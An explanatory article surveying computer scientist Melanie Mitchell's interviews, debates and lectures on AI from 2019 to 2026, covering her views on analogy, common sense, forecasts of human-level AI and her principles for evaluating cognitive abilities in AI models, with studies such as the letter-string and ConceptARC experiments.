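# Melanie Mitchell's podcast interviews and public talks on AI

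## Who is Melanie Mitchell, and where has she spoken about AI?

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist and cognitive scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico for research on complex systems. She studies how people form abstract concepts and draw analogies, and whether machines can do the same. Since publishing *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* in 2019, she has also been a prominent public sceptic of AI. She doubts that today's systems understand the world as people do, or that a runaway machine is the danger most worth preparing for. She has argued this in podcasts, debates and lectures, in columns for *Science*, and in her own newsletter.

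### From astronomy to analogy

Mitchell studied physics, astronomy and mathematics as an undergraduate at Brown University and learned to program to analyse data on variable stars, as she told the interviewer Khari Douglas in the Computing Community Consortium's *Catalyzing Computing Podcast Episode 15*. She became interested in AI after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about how intelligence might emerge from unintelligent parts, such as single neurons. Her accounts of when she read it differ. She told Douglas that she read it in college, but in Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots* she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that she was already teaching high-school mathematics. She repeated the second account in the Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 6*.

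Mitchell tells the rest of the story in much the same way each time. She wrote to Hofstadter at Indiana University and heard nothing. After moving to Boston, she saw a poster at MIT for a talk of his. She went and spoke to him in a crowd of admirers, again without result. She left messages at his office. He never answered during the day, so she called at ten in the evening, and he picked up in an excellent mood and told her to come over. He took her on as an intern, and when he moved to the University of Michigan, she made a last-minute application to its graduate school and followed him.

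Hofstadter became her doctoral adviser and John Holland her co-adviser. Holland had invented genetic algorithms, programs that search for a solution by varying and selecting candidates, much as evolution does. He and his own teacher, Arthur Burks, thought that computing happens in natural systems as well as in machines, and Mitchell still takes this broad view. She took from Hofstadter the conviction that analogy is central to thought. He meant something more ordinary than the analogy puzzles on old exams. For example, a friend describes a quarrel with his wife about loading the dishwasher, and the listener replies that the same thing happened to her. For her dissertation, Mitchell built Copycat, a program that made analogies between short strings of letters, and compared its answers with those of human subjects. She told Douglas that the computer scientists and psychologists on her committee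 each asked why the work belonged in their field.

Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, during an "AI winter", one of the slumps that have followed each wave of optimism in the field. People advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications and write "intelligent systems" or "machine learning" instead. That experience helps explain why she tends to compare the latest boom with earlier ones when hosts ask her about it.

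Mitchell's publications in the 1990s deal largely with genetic algorithms and with cellular automata, grids of simple cells that update themselves by local rules. She later worked on computer vision, and most of her publications in the 2020s return to abstraction and analogy. Her website lists posts at Michigan, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Oregon Graduate Institute and Portland State University, and a long association with the Santa Fe Institute. At the time of the first interviews, in 2019, she was a professor at Portland State and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, where she now holds the James B. Alley Jr. professorship. Before she wrote about AI for the public, she had explained complex systems in *Complexity: A Guided Tour* (2009), which won the Phi Beta Kappa Science Book Award.

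### The meeting at Google

Mitchell's 2019 book began with a meeting that puzzled her, as she told the physicist Sean Carroll in Mindscape's *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*. About five years earlier, some of Google's AI researchers had invited Hofstadter to Mountain View to discuss how to advance the field, and he asked Mitchell, his former student, to come along. He told the engineers how much AI terrified him and how he hated and loathed it, while they sat there, in her words, "mouths agape".

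Hofstadter had spent decades thinking about what he found most profound in human minds, and his main fear was that it would prove easy to automate, rather than that machines would take over. He dreaded that a program running on "cheap tricks" might produce something with the depth of Chopin or Bach. He was thinking of Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by the composer David Cope that used fairly simple statistical pattern matching to compose in the style of dead composers. Hofstadter tried one of its Chopin pieces on an audience of composers and music theorists at the Eastman School of Music, and they could not tell which piece was the real Chopin. Carroll asked whether Hofstadter would mind less if automating it were difficult. Mitchell was wary of speaking for him, but her impression was "the harder it is, the better".

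The engineers were sure that deep learning and huge stores of data were bringing human-level AI much closer. Hofstadter, who dreaded this, and the engineers both thought machines might soon match the human mind, which Mitchell found very unlikely. She told Carroll that she shared neither his terror nor their optimism. But she knew her own narrow area better than the field as a whole, so she decided to find out the real state of AI, and the book is the result. This account is Mitchell's own recollection, told years later, and it is better evidence of why she wrote the book than of what Google's researchers thought.

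Carroll pressed Mitchell on the warnings about superintelligent machines from famous outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Working researchers had dismissed these warnings, but he was unconvinced, since people immersed in daily difficulties can miss something big. Mitchell agreed that her book was an attempt to step back from those difficulties. She brought up Ray Kurzweil, the best-known promoter of the "singularity", who by her account expected machines to reach the human level within ten years and then quickly go far beyond it. Kurzweil answers doubters by saying that an exponential curve never looks exponential to someone in the middle of it, but Carroll pointed out that some curves don't look exponential because they aren't.

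### The words the interviews take for granted

A neural network is a program made of many simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker as it learns from examples. Deep learning means training neural networks that have several layers of units between input and output. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

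Mitchell explained to Carroll how such a network learns by describing its ancestor, the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s. A perceptron takes in several numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The weights start out random. When the perceptron gives a wrong answer, the learning procedure adjusts the weights slightly before moving to the next example.

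Around 1970 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured programming machines with explicit rules, proved that perceptrons could not learn many useful things, however much data they had, because they had no layer between input and output. A "hidden" layer of units there can learn to represent intermediate features, such as the loop in a handwritten 9. But nobody knew how to work out how much each hidden unit had contributed to a mistake. Back-propagation, which Mitchell dates to the later 1970s, does this by working backwards from the error at the output, and networks still learn that way. She warned Carroll's listeners that "deep" refers to the number of layers, not to profundity.

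### Where she has spoken

The book led to her first round of invitations. She appeared on Mindscape in October 2019 and on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Melanie Mitchell*) in the last days of December. In spring 2021, TWIML AI's *Complexity and Intelligence with Melanie Mitchell* (2021) covered her attempts to get machines to make analogies. Her new paper that year, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, was the subject of a two-and-a-half-hour conversation on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast for a technical audience. Podknife's *Why AI is harder than we think* (2021) dates the episode to 25 July. She also discussed the paper on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 036*) and, in November, on Many Minds (2021).

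Other hosts wanted to discuss the dangers of AI. In *Existential risk from AI*, Harris (2021) introduced Mitchell as a leading sceptic on the subject, which worried him a good deal. He pointed listeners to her earlier debate with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, on the Munk Debates podcast. That debate was separate from the much larger one that the same Canadian organisation held on 22 June 2023 at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. There, Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then of Meta, argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute argued for it. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) and the transcript in The Hub (2023) contain interviews that the host, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded with each speaker beforehand, not the debate itself. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on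 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) embeds the video of the debate.

By September 2023, Mitchell was back on Machine Learning Street Talk. In that episode, *Prof. Melanie Mitchell 2.0* (2023), she called for testing AI with experimental methods from cognitive science. A year later, she announced in *Podcast on "The Nature of Intelligence"* that she would co-host a six-episode podcast for the Santa Fe Institute with Abha Eli Phoboo. In the finale, she told Phoboo that she had wanted to hear from cognitive scientists because people at the big AI companies had been getting most of the airtime.

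After that, her appearances are mostly lectures. Her website lists nearly forty talks between January 2025 and early October 2026, to audiences that include judges, journalists and staff at Apple. Many are repeats. She gave "AI's Challenge of Understanding the World" seven times in the first half of 2025 and "Six Principles For Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in AI Models" five times between May and September 2026, so a good recording of one can stand in for several. The titles also show her focus shifting from what machines understand to how to evaluate that understanding.

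Her most recent interviews continue this shift. The neuroscientist David Eagleman interviewed her for *What do babies, animals, and AI have in common*, episode 158 of his weekly show Inner Cosmos. Play Podcasts' *Inner Cosmos with David Eagleman* dates episode 153 to 11 May 2026, so hers would have come out around the middle of June. Strogatz interviewed her again for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence* (2026) and called her perhaps the show's first "return champion".

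| Date | Host or occasion | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2019 | Mindscape, Sean Carroll | Common sense and the limits of deep learning | Audio, full transcript |
| 28 December 2019 | Lex Fridman Podcast, no. 61 | Concepts, analogies, fear of superintelligence | Recording, timed show notes, machine-made transcript |
| 7 April 2021 | Towards Data Science podcast, Jeremie Harris | Doubts about existential risk | Audio, transcript with errors |
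| 19 April 2021 | *The Joy of x*, Quanta Magazine, Steven Strogatz | Analogy and general intelligence | Audio, full transcript |
| 25 July 2021 | Machine Learning Street Talk, no. 57 | Why AI is harder than people think | Recording |
| 22 June 2023 | Munk Debate, Toronto | Whether AI poses an existential threat | Video; transcript of the interviews beforehand |
| 10 September 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Understanding and faulty benchmarks | Recording, show notes |
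| Autumn 2024, finale 4 December | "The Nature of Intelligence", Santa Fe Institute | Intelligence in humans, animals and machines | Audio, transcripts |
| 27 March 2025 | Princeton public lecture, with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan | Cutting through AI hype | Entry in her list of talks |
| 4 December 2025 | Invited talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, San Diego | Testing babies, animals and AI as "alien intelligences" | Pictures from the talk, related essay |
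| About mid-June 2026 | Inner Cosmos, David Eagleman | Babies, animals and AI | Audio, video |
| 20 August 2026 | *The Joy of Why*, Quanta Magazine, Steven Strogatz | How to measure machine cognition | Audio, full transcript |

For autumn 2026, Mitchell lists a seminar at Berkeley on 23 September about how researchers in AI and cognitive science conceive of intelligence. She also lists lectures in Kansas City on 20 October, at Arizona State University on 27 October and at the University of Geneva on 5 November.

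The transcripts vary in reliability. Karpathy explains in *Lexicap* that he used OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-recognition program, to transcribe the Fridman interviews, including Mitchell's. The Towards Data Science transcript writes "Boston" for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose principle Mitchell disputes. The Santa Fe Institute's transcript of the finale has "John Carlo Rota" for the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, and another copy of the series, Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 1*, has "Abba Elifobu" for Phoboo. Editors tidied the wording of Douglas's interview for readability. Anyone quoting Mitchell exactly should check the audio first.

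## What did she say about understanding and analogy from 2019 to 2021?

In these years Mitchell argued that machines were becoming very good at particular tasks without learning the concepts that people use to do them. In her view, people apply concepts to new situations by analogy, seeing one situation as essentially the same as another. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, so most of her examples come from image recognition, games and self-driving cars.

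### Upside-down fire trucks

On Mindscape in October 2019, Mitchell explained to Carroll how image-recognition networks work. Most were convolutional neural networks, which are loosely based on what neuroscientists knew about vision in the 1950s. Each unit in the lowest layer responds only to certain patterns in one small patch of the picture. Nobody programs these units to find edges, but after training on many images, the lowest layer contains edge detectors, much as the brain does.

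It is much harder to find out what the rest of the network has learned. A network that seems to recognise faces may be relying on a texture that happened to appear with certain faces in its training pictures, and nobody can easily tell this from its millions or billions of weights. Mitchell described an experiment in which researchers trained a network to recognise fire trucks, then used Photoshop to put the trucks upside down, sideways or in the sky. The network misidentified the trucks, though a person would have recognised them. She concluded that it wasn't clear what the researchers had trained it to recognise.

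Mitchell argued, in effect, that training the network on more pictures, including odd ones, would not be enough because new odd cases will always turn up. Most driving is uneventful, but now and then there is a siren, a tumbleweed or a snowman by the road. A human driver knows that the snowman won't cross, but a self-driving car does not. She had heard that these cars kept braking for things no human would consider obstacles.

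The car lacks common sense, which she called an umbrella term for everything people do without thinking about it. Douglas Lenat had spent about thirty years on Cyc, a project that tried to write common sense down as statements in a logical language, such as that every human has a mother, nobody can be in two places at once, and coffee left in a cold room gets cold. Carroll mentioned an estimate that Cyc was 5% of the way there. Mitchell thought the figure "crazy", because nobody could list everything that people know.

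She was more hopeful about building in a few basic ideas, such as that the world contains objects and that some events cause others, and letting the machine learn the rest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was paying groups to simulate a baby's development up to eighteen months and to test the result with experiments that psychologists use on babies. Many deep-learning researchers regarded building in such ideas as cheating. They also remembered that older AI programs, which ran on hand-written rules, had always failed in situations their programmers hadn't foreseen. The two sides disagreed about whether a machine could learn what objects and causes are from data alone, which Mitchell said was unclear.

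Carroll worried that specialists might miss a large change, but he agreed with Mitchell that huge data sets were unlikely to produce common sense. He joked that a computer with a human grasp of numbers might no longer be good at cube roots. Mitchell told him that Hofstadter had asked in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* whether a smart computer would be able to add fast. Hofstadter's answer was no, because to a mind the number three is a full concept with "a lot of baggage".

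### Copycat

On the Lex Fridman Podcast that December, Mitchell described a concept as a basic unit of thought that is closer to some concepts than to others. Her example was "podcast interview", a concept that was new to her that year. She had given another interview in Washington three days earlier, and although the host, microphones and questions were different, it was essentially the same situation. She could extend the concept to a newspaper reporter who emails written questions by matching the reporter to Fridman and the written questions to his spoken ones.

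This is why she puts analogy at the core of thought. Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander had argued in their book *Surfaces and Essences* that there is no thinking without concepts and no concepts without analogies. Their argument depends on a very broad sense of "analogy" that includes almost any recognition of sameness, and a reader could fairly wonder what it leaves out. With Copycat, which she began in 1984, Mitchell tried to make the idea precise enough to run on a computer.

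The program worked only with letters. It had the order of the alphabet and the ideas of "successor" and "sameness" built in. Many small pieces of code, or agents, did the work. Each agent picked a place to look, checked for one kind of thing there, and marked anything it found in a shared "workspace". Other agents then built connections between the marked items. The contents of the workspace affected where the agents looked next, as a person's first glance at a scene guides the second. Mitchell contrasted this with a network in which the input passes through the layers once to produce an answer.

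She gave Fridman this puzzle: if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? A longer string, pqrs, better shows what the program has to do. Some of its agents detect that b follows a and c follows b, and they mark abc as a run of successive letters. Others find the same kind of run in pqrs. Comparing abc with abd shows that the last letter was replaced by its successor. The program can then match the two runs as wholes, first letter to first and last to last, even though pqrs has one more letter. So c corresponds to s, and replacing s with its successor gives pqrt.

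Other answers fit the example just as exactly. If the rule is "change c to d", then pqrs stays as it is, because it contains no c. If the rule is "make the last letter d", the answer is pqrd, and if it is "replace the third letter by its successor", the answer is pqss. Logic does not rule any of these out. Most of us would still say that they miss the point, and Mitchell wanted a program that could get the point. (She later used puzzles of this kind to test language models.)

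Mitchell herself told Fridman about a serious limitation of Copycat. It could not form new concepts, because all its concepts were innate. She thought the most important open problem in AI was how to form concepts and use them fluidly, and Copycat dealt only with using them.

### "More than a hundred years"

Fridman asked Mitchell how long it would be before someone created an intelligence she would accept as human-level or better. She protested that the question was unfair, then said "more than a hundred years". In her book she had quoted someone who said human-level intelligence was a hundred Nobel Prizes away, and she liked this measure because it counts the discoveries still to be made.

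She thought people forecast AI badly because they understand their own intelligence poorly. Marvin Minsky is said to have assigned computer vision to undergraduates as a summer project. Seeing feels effortless, so it didn't seem hard to program.

Mitchell expected the methods of 2019 to keep improving at narrow tasks and then hit "fundamental limits". She attributed these limits to the methods' reliance on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and on feedforward networks, which pass information in only one direction. "I might be wrong, but that's what I think," she added. Earlier in the interview, she had said that brute force, meaning big data and huge networks, had already taken the field further than she would have expected.

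Fridman told Mitchell he was torn. He agreed that something like human intelligence was much further off than people realised, but he increasingly thought that deep learning would go further than the sceptics expected, and that researchers were still early in finding out how far. Mitchell said this was "certainly possible". They mainly disagreed about how much existing methods could achieve before AI reached human-like intelligence.

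Mitchell thought LeCun was probably right that machines would have to learn without labels, but she expected this to be harder than people thought, at least if machines were to do it as humans do. She had also come to believe that it would be very hard for a machine without a body to learn what it needed to know about the world.

### The paddle in Breakout

Strogatz had written in *The New York Times* that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, made him think such machines might go on to do science. Mitchell expressed doubt about this on Twitter and explained why on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x* in April 2021. Chess has fixed rules, a definite board state and fairly few legal moves, and the real world has none of these. She also noted that we expect a person with a brilliant intuition for Go to be clever about other things, but AlphaGo and AlphaZero could not apply their skill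 to any field except the one they had trained on.

Her best-known example is Breakout, a 1970s Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought, trained a program that learned the game from pixels and played it far better than people. Other researchers then moved the paddle up slightly, by two pixels as Mitchell had told Carroll, which a human player would hardly notice. She told Strogatz that the program "couldn't adapt" because it had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle or a ball.

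This is good evidence that a machine can achieve a superhuman score without having the concepts a human player would have. It is weaker evidence about machines in general, because the program had only ever seen one game, with the paddle always at the same height. Nothing in its training gave it a reason to distinguish the paddle from its position.

Mitchell also used self-driving cars as an example with higher stakes. A human driver stops for a cinder block but may drive over a tumbleweed. Engineers have to choose how certain a self-driving car must be of an obstacle before it brakes. If they set the threshold low, the car keeps stopping for nothing and other drivers rear-end it. If they set it high, the car may hit somebody, as an Uber car did in Arizona. Mitchell doubted that people use such a threshold, because they know so much more than the car does about what is in front of them.

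### Four fallacies

Mitchell generalised from these examples to a set of fallacies about AI in a lecture she gave at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in March 2021 and repeated elsewhere into 2022. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, summarise the workshop version, which had five fallacies. Her paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, lists four and includes the fifth under the fourth. She begins it with the self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020, and asks why the field keeps swinging between confidence and disappointment.

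The first fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any advance in narrow AI is a step towards general AI. People said this of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and later of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which one person called a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell answered with a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said such claims were like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon.

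People also assume that machines will find the same things easy or hard as they do. When DeepMind's researchers described Go as among "the most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked, "Challenging for whom?" The psychologist Gary Marcus had pointed out that charades is much harder for a machine than Go, since a player has to act, use language and guess what other people are thinking. She took the explanation from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Evolution has had a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, and reasoning is a thin layer on top, so we don't notice how much work the easy things take.

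The third fallacy Mitchell describes is about the words researchers use for their programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and advised him to name it G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced. Mitchell found that the habit persisted. An IBM executive had said that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and AlphaGo's lead researcher had talked about what the program "thought" of its chances. Researchers might mean such words only as shorthand, but she believed that the words affected how they saw their own systems. Millhouse and colleagues note that Mitchell, who thinks analogy is central to intelligence, is here describing a case of analogy going wrong.

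The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had reasoned that the brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks only billions, and that hardware engineers would close the gap. Mitchell objected that thinking depends on the body. She cited findings that the brain systems for thought are closely tied to those for sensing and moving, and that everyday language is full of physical metaphors. She extended the point to emotions and social life, and used it against warnings about superintelligence. But because this evidence comes from humans, it supports the claim that human thought grew out of having a body and leaves open whether all intelligence must. That may be why she wrote only that it is "not at all clear" that these things can be separated.

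On Machine Learning Street Talk that July, Tim Scarfe, Keith Duggar and Letitia Parcalabescu went through the paper with her. The episode's chapters range from GPT-3 and wishful mnemonics to Copycat, and one asks how humanlike we should want a machine's features to be. Mitchell had addressed a broader version of that question in a footnote to the paper, writing that machines that are to work with people in a human world will need the same basic knowledge of it. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021) reports that Reddit's machine-learning forum was "pretty harsh" on the paper. The reviewer also found flaws in it, but thought it valuable for working out where one disagrees.

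### How the claims have fared

Strogatz interviewed Mitchell again in July 2026, for an episode that Quanta Magazine published in August, and asked what had surprised her most. She was surprised that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get the field to where it was, and said, "I never would've dreamed it." Her answer makes Carroll's worry about specialists look more justified than it did in 2019, although he hadn't expected so much progress from data either.

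The "fundamental limits" had not stopped the field where Mitchell expected, partly because she had tied them to supervised learning, while large language models learn mostly by prediction, which needs no human labels. In 2021 she had named this kind of learning as one of several promising new approaches. She had still expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, but five years later no new winter had come.

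GPT-3 is an awkward example of the first fallacy because it now looks very much like a step towards systems that can do many things. The models that followed it converse, write code and solve mathematical problems. Dreyfus's point is still logically correct, since success in one task does not guarantee success in the next, but it did not help predict which successes would lead to more general systems.

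The second fallacy has a mixed record. In 2021 Mitchell put "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest things for machines, and by 2026 she was warning people not to be taken in by how fluently machines talk. But she had also listed complex mathematical problems among the things that are relatively easy for machines. When Strogatz raised AI's recent success in mathematics, she repeated the old dictum that hard things are easy. The dictum is hard to use as a forecast, though, if nobody knows in advance which things will be easy for machines.

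Earlier in the same conversation, Strogatz had read Mitchell her words from 2021 about machines that could not transfer their brilliance. He recalled that the Atari program had to relearn the game when the paddle moved, and asked if this was still true. An AI had just solved the unit distance problem, one of many that the mathematician Paul Erdős left, by joining two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried.

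Mitchell answered that the Atari program was a different kind of system, built for one game. Large language models are "trained on everything", so in some sense they have nothing to transfer. Researchers ask whether a task is "in distribution", meaning similar to what the model saw in training. She thought this was hard to know for large language models because outsiders can't see their training data. She said she didn't know how to talk about transfer in such a case, especially in mathematics, where so much of the subject exists as text or video.

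She granted that the models are "pretty good" at taking something from one area and combining it with another, and that a surprising combination that works is creative. This reminded her of a 1970s program by Lenat that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a human had to pick out the interesting ones. The new systems work on a far larger scale, and she wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had tried and how it had recognised the right one.

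This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens her earlier argument. In 2021 her main evidence that machines lacked general intelligence was their failure to transfer. If nobody can say what would count as transfer for a language model, that argument no longer applies to the most important systems, whatever their real weaknesses. And applying an idea from one field to another is close to what she had always said analogy was for.

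Her forecast of more than a hundred years puts human-level AI after 2119, which was an outlier even when she made it. Her own paper cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which opinions varied a good deal, but the median researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060, about sixty to eighty years earlier than her date.

Her forecast may be hard to judge when the time comes. Mitchell told Fridman that whenever a machine masters a task, as computers did with chess, people decide that the task was not what they meant by intelligence. She expected machines to be intelligent in some sense eventually, but she didn't know how anyone would be sure.

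## How does she think AI systems should be tested?

By 2023 language models were passing exams meant for people, and Mitchell could no longer make her case by listing tasks that machines failed, so she began to ask what a high score proves. According to the show notes for her September 2023 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk, she argued that many benchmarks rest on the doubtful assumption that a machine that does a human task must have humanlike general intelligence. She also wanted researchers to report individual failures as well as averages.

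At a public lecture in Princeton in March 2025, Mitchell asked Arvind Narayanan how to address what researchers were calling a "crisis of evaluation". Chatbots had passed the bar exam and the medical licensing exam, but that didn't mean they could do the other things we expect of a person who has passed. As Narayanan and Mitchell record in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, he replied that lawyers don't answer bar-exam questions all day, and that courts had punished many of them for filing briefs with citations that chatbots had made up. He compared the AI industry to a car industry in which only the manufacturers test the cars, and he called for independent evaluators. He also thought that aiming for a single accuracy figure had worked when each system did one task, but no longer made sense for systems that do many.

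That evening also showed how quickly examples of failure go out of date. Mitchell had said in her talk that ChatGPT couldn't draw a room without an elephant. Narayanan explained that the chatbot relied on a separate image generator and couldn't see the resulting images. He added that Google and OpenAI had just released models that generated images themselves and seemed not to have the problem. "Yeah, I have to update my talk every three days now," Mitchell said.

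### Why a good score can mislead

She gave the full version of her argument in a December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*. She wrote in the abstract that AI systems had beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggled, in ways people don't, with real tasks that call for the same abilities.

Her essay on the talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives several reasons for the gap. The simplest is contamination, where the test questions were in the model's training data. Even if they weren't, a model may piece together an answer from similar questions it has seen, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". A model may also find a shortcut, a feature of the questions that happens to correlate with the right answers.

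Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. An exam may have construct validity for people but not for machines, because its designers assumed that the test-taker would have a human mind and memory. Mitchell complained that most AI studies report only accuracy on one benchmark, without checking whether a model gives the same answer twice or whether a trivial change to the question makes it fail.

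### A horse and some babies

Mitchell offered six principles, taken largely from the study of animals and small children. She began with the researcher's own bias, which she illustrated with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all smiling. The baby is probably happy, but a monkey's smile signifies terror, and the robot's motors are following a program. She used the monkey example again in her 2026 Inner Cosmos interview. People also read human feelings and intentions into anything that talks fluently, which is why she objects to calling AI systems "scheming".

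Her next principle is to doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and to design control experiments that could reveal another explanation. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and name composers by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine, and he could perform even when his trainer was away. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been watching for a slight, involuntary change in the questioner's expression and using it as a cue to stop tapping, and Pfungst could not suppress this change even when he tried.

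Mitchell told Strogatz on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* about an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams. When researchers took the diagrams away, it could still answer the questions, because their wording gave away the answers.

Her other case shows how long such checking can take. In 2007 researchers showed infants a wooden circle with googly eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it up to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle, the "helper". The researchers ran controls, including one for a simple preference for upward motion, and concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

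In 2012 a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill in the helper scene but not in the other. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants' preference switched too, and when the circle bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly. J. K. Hamlin, the first author of the original paper, answered in 2015 that small differences in Scarf's scenes might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories, with many more infants, found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell took no position on what infants know. She wanted AI researchers to challenge one another's results as persistently, and said that conference reviewers discouraged this by dismissing such work as "incremental".

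### Letter strings in a strange alphabet

Mitchell also tells researchers to vary the test. Her own example began in 2023, when the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported a result that went against her: GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including the letter-string puzzles she had built Copycat to solve.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some puzzles used the ordinary alphabet. For others, they reordered between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new order. For example, if the alphabet starts a, u, c, d, e, changing aucd to auce still means replacing the last letter with the one that follows it. A solver who understands this rule only needs to look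 up the next letter.

On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' scores fell sharply. This contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, which added complications such as a reversed or longer string. People got only 36% right with one such complication and 26% with three. The study therefore gives good evidence that people are robust on easy analogies, but much less evidence about hard ones.

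The best answer to Mitchell's argument comes from Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), who had already replied to an earlier version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They hold that success on many new problems is itself evidence of competence. They had invented many of their problems from scratch, including number grids modelled on a well-known intelligence test. They argue it was "simply not plausible" that these problems or close copies were already on the internet, so the models could not just be repeating their training data.

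They thought the strange alphabets had exposed a different weakness, in counting. To use a shuffled alphabet, a solver must keep track of positions in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the letters' positions and did about as well as people. They conceded that people don't need a program to count letters. But a test of analogy is a poor one if a model fails it because it can't count. Mitchell warns against this mistake in her own principles.

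Lewis and Mitchell's fuller study gives a partial answer. They confirmed that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet. They also took the number grids that Webb's group had invented and moved the blank square, which had always been at the bottom right. People's scores rose slightly, from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%, even though it had located the blank every time in a separate check. Difficulty counting letters cannot explain that drop. However, replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to the models' performance, which supports Webb's position. Both groups tested models that are now several generations old, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test any models trained specifically to reason.

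### The right grid for the wrong reason

Another of Mitchell's principles is to be curious about how a model gets its score, and she is baffled that so few AI researchers seem to be. Her example is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on ideas that people have from early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple spatial relations.

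ConceptARC is the easier version of ARC that Mitchell's group built around single concepts, such as "inside and outside". In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), she and two colleagues used it to test GPT-4 and still found "a large gap" between people and machines. A year later, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% on a set of ARC puzzles, largely closing the gap in scores.

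In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, investigated what produced such scores. They gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for the finished grid and for the rule in words. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. They could compare the models' answers with those of people who had taken the same test earlier.

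At its best, o3 got 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of Claude's, came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. In her keynote, Mitchell rounded these figures, saying that when the grid was right, models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%.

One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. The models received the colours as code numbers, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary, so the rule could fail if somebody recoloured the puzzle.

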